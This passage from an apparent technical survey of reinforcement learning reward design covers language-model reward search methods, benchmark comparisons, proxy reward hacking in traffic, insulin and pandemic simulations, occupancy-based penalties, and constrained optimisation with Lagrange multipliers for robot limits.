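Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps. In practice, CARD accepts a reward that orders successes and failures correctly at least about 80% of the time. Otherwise, it skips training and reports the misordered trajectories to the language model.

Sun and colleagues divide by length because success often ends an episode early, so a long failed episode can earn more total reward than a short successful one. But the agent maximises the total, so a reward can pass the test even if it rewards failure more than success. For example, the arm earns 5 points for touching its target, which ends the episode, or 0.1 points per step for hovering. At $\gamma = 0.99$, touching the target after 20 steps earns about 4.1 points, or 0.20 per step. Hovering for 200 steps earns about 8.7 points, or 0.04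 per step. The reward passes the test because touching earns more per step, but an agent trained on it would earn more in total by hovering.

On 12 manipulation tasks, CARD did about as well as Eureka or better, while using about 14,000 tokens of model input and output per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. A third round of revision helped on two of the harder tasks but made performance considerably worse on two others, perhaps because the model changed a reward that was already good.

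Saving training runs matters more than saving tokens. Jaswal and colleagues used 6 to 7 GPU hours on each 30-candidate search for a simulated robot, while the language model cost $3 to $11 per search. Screening may also catch fewer bad rewards as models improve. During development of its own method, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each candidate gave an expert demonstration a higher reward than random behaviour. This check is weaker than CARD's, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

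### Keeping more than one candidate

Eureka keeps only the best program, so it can discard a reward that would have become better after one more edit. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps several separate populations of rewards. The language model either changes one component of a parent program or combines the best components of two. A new reward joins its population only if its fitness is at least the population's average, and programs occasionally move between populations to keep them varied.

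Hazra and colleagues also object that Eureka needs a benchmark score. They argue that anyone who could write a good score for a task such as driving could probably write a good reward. In REvolve, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better one. The Elo system, designed for ranking chess players, converts these choices into fitness scores. People also tick boxes to mark aspects of the behaviour that were good or needed work, and the model receives this feedback when it revises the reward.

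Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organise the search as a tree. Each node is a reward with its training results, and its children are revisions of it. To decide which branch to extend, RF-Agent gives each child the score

$$\hat Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

$\hat Q$ is based on the task scores of the reward and its descendants, rescaled from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of visits, and $v$ is based on the language model's own estimate of how well the reward would train. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search proceeds.

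Suppose one branch has $\hat Q = 0.9$ after eight visits and another has $\hat Q = 0.5$ after one, with equal $v$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores without $v$ are 1.28 and 1.57, so RF-Agent chooses the less-visited branch. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 0.98 and 0.71, so it chooses the branch with the higher $\hat Q$. It then asks the model for one of five kinds of revision: changing the reward's structure, changing its weights, borrowing from a high-scoring reward, reasoning from the branch's history, or writing a deliberately different reward.

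Gao and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o and 80 candidates per search, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven tasks, against 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, an expert-written reward scores 1 and training directly on the task measure scores 0. Much of the gap comes from cabinet opening, where the expert reward achieved only 0.11 and training on the task measure achieved 0.04. Dividing by this small difference inflates every method's score. Without that task, RF-Agent leads by much less, averaging about 1.34 against 1.11 for REvolve and 1.19 for Eureka.

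*MLREF* (2026) reuses individual reward components instead of whole programs across rounds, and reports improvements of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over earlier methods.

### Replacing the benchmark score with a video judge

A success rate can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA, which judges policies with a vision-language model, a model that takes images as well as text. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with components for them. After training, it examines images and reward values from several episodes, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the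 code.

In one example, a humanoid robot was instructed to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The robot leaned its torso against the package instead of using both hands. The judge scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reported weak contact. The model then added a term equal to the smaller of the two hands' contact values and multiplied the reward for moving the package by this term. If only one hand touches the package, the term is 0, so moving the package forward no longer earns that reward.

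By the second round, the robot delivered the package every time, but its alignment score, a rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, began at 0.30 and rose to 0.68 over further rounds. Eureka scored 0.28 on the same task.

Lee and colleagues ran three seeds on each of 16 tasks. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA scored 0.95 for alignment and succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 0.87 and 87% for Eureka. On four longer HumanoidBench tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for alignment, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's. When they added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, the visual analysis produced most of the improvement, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

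The alignment scores call for some caution because another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, assigned them from video. RDA had optimised its rewards against a similar judge, GPT-5, and the two models may make the same errors. Still, the difference between pushing a package and throwing it is obvious on video, so at least part of the gain is probably real. RDA also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

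### Six methods under one budget

These results come from different simulators, language models and budgets, so they don't show which method is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that reimplements 14 methods in one framework and compares six of them: Eureka, CARD, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA and R\*, which extends Eureka by recombining reward components and refitting their numbers. It compares them on 21 tasks from MuJoCo, Meta-World, HumanoidBench and Assistax, which simulates a robot arm helping a patient with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except that CARD trained only four policies in total.

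REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than expected given that it had only about a tenth of the others' training steps.

RF-Agent's reported lead therefore didn't carry over. A stronger language model may reduce the benefit of a clever search, though BIRD didn't vary the model to check. The shorter search may also have hurt RF-Agent, since its original version ran for 11 rounds and five rounds leave little time for its search tree to grow. BIRD replaced REvolve's human judges with the benchmark's own measures, so the comparison tests REvolve's populations but not its use of human preferences.

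### Which design choices help

The BIRD team then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. The tests covered nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each candidate by the training checkpoint that earned the most under the candidate's own reward, instead of by the final policy;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
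- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

Tips on reward engineering, the environment's source code, larger populations and having the model describe a design before coding it, as RF-Agent does, showed no clear benefit. With 30 tests at the 95% level, one or two would probably look clear by chance, so the four choices that did show a clear benefit may include a false positive. Splitting the search into two populations did not clearly help either. Separate populations are REvolve's most distinctive feature, so it is uncertain why REvolve performed well.

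Each additional round of revision helped less, probably because later revisions mainly adjusted the weights of existing terms. On Meta-World, the average EPIC distance between the revised rewards and the benchmark's own reward rose slightly over five rounds, and rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies.

Eureka can generate a fixed number of candidate reward functions in one large round or several smaller ones. With 16 candidates in total, the split made no difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, but a single round of 16 did worst on the other three, which were harder. Similarly, in an earlier test by Ma and colleagues, two rounds of 16 candidates beat one round of 32. Feedback between rounds seems to help when the first round leaves the task unsolved.

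Sometimes no revision of the reward is enough, because the policy lacks the information it needs. Jaswal and colleagues evolved rewards alone on two harder grid-world tasks and reached success rates of 19% and 1%. When they also evolved what the agent observes, the rates were 99% and 85%.

Finally, the BIRD team built a method of its own. Starting from RDA, it tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one that beat RDA by 0.21 in success rate, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. The result, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

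- The model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search judges the checkpoint that scored highest under the candidate's own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score, twice.
- The judge sees the simulator's state as well as images.
- The search keeps the current best reward until another beats it.

ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's measures instead of the judge's rating.

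Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept those ranks when the team excluded the seven tasks used at any point in development, so the result isn't just a product of tuning to those tasks. It is less clear which of the five choices contributed to the result, because the last step of the search changed several things at once.

Both recipes also start each policy from the best one so far, as RDA does. A policy in the fifth round may therefore have trained for up to five million steps under a series of rewards, while most of the other methods give each policy one million steps under a single reward. This can't fully explain their results, since RDA had the same advantage and ranked lower. But it means the last reward might not produce an equally good policy if training started from scratch.

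### Whether high scores reflect the intended behaviour

Two BIRD researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot did the task (completion) and, for most clips, whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
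|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two weakest correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the benchmark scores, probably because the raters couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. The weak correlation there may come from the video rather than the score. On HumanoidBench, the scores were more favorable than the judgments of the raters, who saw robots collecting reward for movements that didn't look like walking or crawling.

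The earlier finding that nine HumanoidBench policies scored well but looked unnatural comes from these ratings. There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. Where they rated the same clips, their naturalness ratings correlated at only 0.54, against 0.83 for completion. On HumanoidBench, however, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked every one as high-confidence.

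Scripted policies earned similar reward, so the case doesn't rest on the raters' taste alone. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, so a robot can score well without taking anything like a normal step. The nine learned policies suggest that reward searches find such loopholes in practice. But across all suites, the raters gave a very low naturalness score to only 11 (15%) of the 75 clips they scored highly for completion.

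On Assistax, one policy for scratching an itch earned a high reference reward, although the simulator at one point measured it pressing on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for the patient's preferences. A search that ranked candidates by the reference reward alone could have kept this policy as a success.

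A video judge might not have caught it either, because force is hard to see. On poor policies, the completion ratings from BIRD's vision-language judge were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings, but on the best policies its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the human error stayed near 0.23. Unsupervised methods such as RDA and ERA-U may therefore choose less reliably between candidates as their policies improve. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this only by watching the clips.

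## Proxy rewards whose correlation with the true reward breaks under optimisation

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people are driving. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used it as the proxy reward for a few automated cars among simulated human drivers where an on-ramp joins a motorway. Cars controlled by small policy networks learned to merge, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

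Stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy reward even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let one car in, so that all 21 average 27. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other 20 keep driving at 30, and the average across all 21 is 28.6.

### The test environments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of these environments to study how to prevent such failures. In the one that simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, they swapped the proxy and the true reward.

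| Environment | Agent's action | Proxy reward | True reward | Characteristic hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of each automated car | Average speed | Short commutes | Block the on-ramp |
| Insulin, 2022 version | Dose every five minutes | Low health risk | Low cost of treatment | Lower the risk with more insulin, at a higher total cost |
| Insulin, 2024 version | Dose every five minutes | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Save money at the expense of the patient's health |
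| Pandemic | Tighten, loosen or keep restrictions | Public health and the economy | The same, plus political cost | Impose restrictions before people see an outbreak |

The traffic and insulin tasks have continuous actions. The pandemic task has only three actions, so it is weaker evidence about continuous control.

In the two insulin versions, whether a result counts as a failure depends on which function the researchers treat as the true reward. In the 2022 version, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. That is a failure only for a patient who cares about cost alone, but few people would dispute that the 2024 hack is a failure.

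### More capable agents and sudden drops

To test whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of their nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those cases, three in traffic simulations and one in the pandemic simulation, the true reward fell suddenly at some network size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the fifth, the insulin task, it declined gradually.

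Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so they also tested other measures. Rounding the cars' accelerations to coarser steps left the proxy reward about the same and raised the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. Greater capability didn't always lower the true reward, however. In traffic, for instance, penalising acceleration too lightly did no harm at any network size.

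A sudden drop in true reward is hard to predict from smaller agents, so they also tried to detect hacking without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. One detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task. Random guessing would give 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on this measure in at least one task.

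These results date from 2022. Later work defines when a proxy is reasonable and offers a way to keep the agent from behaviour for which the proxy stops being reasonable.

### Occupancy measures

Both depend on a description of where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. In other words, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The shares add up to 1. (With continuous states and actions, $\mu_\pi$ is a density.) If a car spends half of its discounted time standing on the ramp, the pairs that consist of a ramp position and zero acceleration have a total occupancy of 0.5.

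A policy's return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the average reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies can therefore earn different returns only if their occupancy measures differ.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want over some familiar range of behaviour. The researchers represent that range with a reference policy, which imitates a standard formula for human driving in the traffic task, a classical feedback controller in the insulin task, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies in the pandemic task.

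In what follows, $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ is the proxy and $r$ is a correlation. Let $Z$ be the true reward, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let $\hat Z$ be the proxy rescaled in the same way. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\hat Z\,Z\right] = r, \qquad r > 0$$

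The definition does not limit how far the two rewards may differ where the reference policy never goes. It also covers learned rewards. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's data is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8, even if the good fit comes from a spurious feature.

The correlation between two rewards depends partly on the behaviour being compared. Pan and colleagues compared whole trips by their own trained agents and found that average speed and commute time were the only pair of rewards that correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same pair when they compared individual states and actions under human-like driving.

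In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an $r$-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition of a misspecified reward is stricter on the proxy, because it compares the proxy's best policy with the best achievable one. With human driving as the reference, a proxy whose best policy is mediocre but still better than human driving is misspecified without being hackable. What counts as hacking therefore depends on the reference policy, and if that policy is bad enough, almost nothing does.

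### A lower bound on the true reward

Let $G$ be the average of $Z$ under a new policy, which is how much the policy gains on the reference in true reward, measured in standard deviations. Let $\hat G$ be the same for the proxy. A designer can measure $\hat G$ but not $G$. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a minimum for $G$:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

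The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the reference. It divides by the reference occupancy, so spending more time in states the reference policy rarely visits increases it sharply. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp. If the new policy spends 5% there and otherwise behaves as before, $\chi^2$ is about 0.16. If it spends 50% there, $\chi^2$ is about 24. The theorem requires that the new policy does nothing the reference policy never does, since the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

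The proof is short:

1. Take the quantity $\hat Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$.
2. Under the new policy its mean is $\hat G - rG$.
3. This mean has moved away from 0 only because the occupancy has changed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of any quantity can move by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore $\hat G - rG \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.
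4. Solving for $G$ gives the theorem.

With $r = 0.8$, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6. Compare a policy that stays near the reference with one that has moved much further away:

| | Small divergence | Large divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $\chi^2$ | 0.25 | 4 |
| Proxy gain $\hat G$ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Penalty $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Guaranteed true gain | 0.125 | −0.25 |

The second policy scores higher on the proxy, and its true reward may also have improved, but the theorem no longer rules out a loss of up to a quarter of a standard deviation in true reward.

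Further optimisation tends to lower the guarantee. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so at $r = 0.8$ a policy needs more than 60% of the largest gain possible at its divergence for the guarantee to be positive. This can be easy near the reference policy. Further away, the highest proxy reward available anywhere limits the gain, while the divergence can keep growing.

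### From the bound to a training penalty

Maximising the bound is the same as maximising the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the occupancy of a neural network policy directly. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates the ratio of the two occupancies with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' data apart. Each round goes as follows:

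1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect trajectories from both.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish states and actions of the current policy from those of the reference. If it gives a pair an 80% chance of coming from the current policy, the current policy visits that pair about $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as often.
3. Average these ratios over the current policy's data and subtract 1, which gives an estimate of $\chi^2$.
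4. Replace each reward with

$$\hat R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right)$$

5. Update the policy on these rewards with PPO.

A car that stands on the ramp far more often than human drivers do is now penalised at every step. If it visits a state less often than the reference does, it receives a small bonus there. The penalty changes every round as the policy changes, so the reward is dynamic even though the proxy in it is fixed. PPO suits this reward because each batch uses only the latest penalty.

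Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the difference between two distributions. Its penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio. KL penalises a pair that the policy visits 100 times as often as the reference does only twice as much as one that it visits 10 times as often, whereas chi-squared penalises it about ten times as much.

### Why similar actions can lead to different states

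Penalising changes in action probabilities is simpler, since both policies output those directly, and developers of language models commonly do this. In control, however, small changes in action add up. If an insulin pump gives slightly less than the reference policy would at each of its 288 daily decisions, the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range even though no single dose looks unusual.

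In an example adapted from a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of choosing an action that leads permanently to a bad one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it spends 50% of its discounted time in the good state. Raising the chance to 2% barely changes the action probabilities but reduces that share to 34%. With longer horizons, even smaller changes in the probabilities have the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues use this effect to prove that no penalty of this type, however the designer scales it, can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment.

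### Results in the three environments

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). For each kind of penalty, it shows the best result across both divergences and all strengths tested.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
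| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in the traffic and insulin tasks, and about 20% in the pandemic task. Penalising action probabilities did nearly as well in traffic but gave no real improvement in the other two tasks. Chi-squared divergence worked better than KL for traffic and insulin, while KL worked better for the pandemic.

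These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, something a designer who needed the method wouldn't have. Their full results show how much this choice matters. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions worked best at a fifth of $\sigma$. At half that strength, the median was still good but results varied enormously between runs. At a quarter of the best strength, the agent hacked the reward almost as badly as with no penalty. The change is as abrupt as the drops that Pan and colleagues saw with larger networks.

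A stronger penalty isn't always safer. In the insulin task, a penalty five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the reference policy. In theory this shouldn't happen, because the reference policy has no divergence from itself and so is always available as a safe choice. The probable causes are errors in the estimated penalty and incomplete training.

### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

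Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\,\in\,\mathcal{R}_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inner minimum has an exact solution, which turns the objective into

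$$r\,\hat G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat G^2}$$

This follows from splitting the true reward into $r$ times the proxy plus an uncorrelated part of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The first part contributes $r\hat G$. An adversary chooses the second part to reduce the true reward as much as possible, but it can exploit only the portion of the policy's shift that didn't raise the proxy, which is measured by $\chi^2 - \hat G^2$.

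For the two policies in the earlier example, the worst cases are 0.14 and −0.24, slightly higher than the original bounds of 0.125 and −0.25. The new formula is never lower than the original because it gives the exact worst case. But both formulas are positive under the same condition, $\hat G > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. Its benefit is that it can rank the candidates differently, so training can produce a different policy.

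A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the gap between cars. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which rules out implausible rewards. The designer can also inspect the worst-case weights to see which part of the reward the policy is most exposed to.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates in each round to estimate the ratios well, and the resulting policies still visited states that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return without changing its objective.

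In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the new method had the best worst-case return, but its true reward was only comparable to ORPO's. The lead on worst-case return is expected, since the method optimises it. A fairer test evaluated the finished policies on 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. In traffic and the pandemic, the new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did best at a few correlations but performed worse when the true reward used features missing from training.

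The worst-case scores leave out any trajectory that reached states the reference policy never visits, because the worst case there is unbounded. Liu and colleagues report separately how much time each policy spent in such states. They detected none in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but caution that the discriminator may have missed them.

### The unknown correlation and the reach of the reference policy

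Both methods need a value for $r$, but a designer who can't write down the true reward can't compute its correlation with the proxy. Overestimating $r$ is dangerous because it can hide a fall in the true reward. For the policy with a proxy gain of 1.0 and a divergence of 4, assuming $r = 0.95$ in the original bound gives a true gain of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation is really 0.8, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25.

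Liu and colleagues choose $r$ without using the true reward. They try several values and keep the one whose policy has the best worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. But the worst-case return depends on the assumed correlation, so a good worst-case return is no evidence that the assumption was right. ORPO's best penalty in traffic, a fifth of $\sigma$, is the one the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. The two methods therefore imply 0.3 and 0.98 for the same pair of rewards, which suggests that $r$ works more as a tuning parameter than as a measurement. Asking people to grade a sample of the reference policy's behaviour could provide an estimate, although the definition requires a grade for every step and people usually judge whole trips.

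The other limit is the reference policy. If every better policy depends on something the reference never does, optimising either guarantee can't find one. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where a policy improves on the reference in both proxy and true reward, using only familiar states and actions, yet the bound can't rise above zero. The pandemic results may reflect this kind of limit. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, so much better policies exist, but they are probably too far from what governments did for the penalty to allow them. With the weaker reference policies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, none of the divergence penalties they tried was enough.

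## Correcting a reward from stated knowledge

Designers can often say what is wrong with a reward. For example, an engineer who sees a robot straining its motors can look up how much torque they tolerate. A knowledge-driven correction changes the reward based on such stated knowledge, without fitting the reward to new preferences, demonstrations or grades. The training system may still measure quantities such as average torque, but the designer specifies their target values in advance. The stated knowledge can also come from a language model.

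### Limits in place of penalty weights

Engineers usually discourage bad movements with weighted penalties. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with SAC, has separate weights for joint acceleration, abrupt actions, unwanted contacts, body tilt, joint limits and sliding feet. Good weights become harder to find as the number of penalties grows. Roy trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while meeting three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. He tried seven weights for each requirement's penalty. With only the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that met every requirement and navigated well.

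A constrained Markov decision process keeps such requirements out of the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here $J$ is the expected task return, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected discounted sum of the $k$-th cost, and $d_k$ is the limit on that sum. A cost can be a physical quantity, such as torque, or it can be 1 whenever something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, in which case the constraint limits how often it happens.

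The most common way to solve this problem gives each cost a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. With one cost, the agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, and after each round the system updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and can fall once it is safely below. In PPO, the only change to the policy update is to replace the advantage with the task advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.

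### One torque limit

Suppose an arm that uses an average torque of $\tau$ newton metres earns $8\tau - \tau^2$ points per step, because more torque moves it faster but too much makes it overshoot. Without a limit, the best torque is 4. The limit on the motor's data sheet is an average of 3. With this limit, the agent maximises $8\tau - \tau^2 - \lambda(\tau - 3)$, so its best torque is $4 - \lambda/2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by half the excess torque after each round.

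| Updates so far | Multiplier | Average torque | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The multiplier settles at 2, the penalty weight an engineer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. If the task reward were doubled, a fixed weight of 2 would let the torque rise to 3.5, but the multiplier would rise to 4 and bring the torque back to 3. If the torque limit were 5, the multiplier would stay at zero, because the arm would not use that much torque even without a penalty.

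The example assumes the agent finds its best torque after every update. A real policy lags, so the multiplier keeps rising while the policy catches up, and the policy then becomes too cautious. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by making the multiplier respond to the current violation and its rate of change, along with the accumulated total. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty, even with a single multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to one cause. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact solution for $\lambda$ jumps between zero and its maximum as the cost crosses the limit.

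Some tuning is therefore still needed. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, a high initial multiplier can interfere with the task, and a high learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate.

### Limits compared with tuned penalties

In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) compared several methods on a simulated 60-kg four-legged robot. The reward was forward speed, and the body's roll and pitch had to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). They chose each method's settings by grid search and ran at least ten repetitions of 500 episodes.

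With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot exceeded the limits in only 3 of 25,000 time steps. It did worse with the Lagrange multiplier, tilting by about 20 degrees, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02. One likely reason is that a multiplier starting near zero needs many updates to become large enough, and the robot exceeds the limit in the meantime. These violations matter much more for a robot that learns in the real world than for one that learns in simulation and only has to respect the limit afterwards.

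Their own method, ROGER, avoids the delay by calculating the weights directly from how close the robot is to each limit. If the robot's estimated roll is half the limit and its pitch is zero, the penalty gets a weight of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and speed gets 0.75. At the limit, speed gets no weight. ROGER broke the limits once in 50,000 steps and reached about 0.6 metres per second, against about 0.3 for the fixed penalty. A real robot of the same type then learned to walk in about an hour, without falling in any of five trials. However, the rule suits quantities, such as tilt, that can be near zero when the robot behaves well. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also tested it on Hopper, which needs torque to hop and tips over easily. ROGER cut torque by 57% compared with the standard reward, but it could not guarantee that the robot wouldn't fall.

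Limits seem to transfer between robots better than weights do. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers with three reward terms and 11 limits. For comparison, they tuned a 12-term reward on the Raibo robot. They then used both schemes to train Anymal C, which is twice as heavy. They changed only the torque weight, reducing it in inverse proportion to mass. The controller trained with limits still followed velocity commands well, while the one trained with 12 weighted terms followed them poorly and moved its joints far from their normal posture. The sizes of the reward terms had changed with the robot, so the old weights no longer balanced them. Kim and colleagues enforced the limits with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply near a limit, so their result supports limits in general rather than Lagrange multipliers in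 particular.

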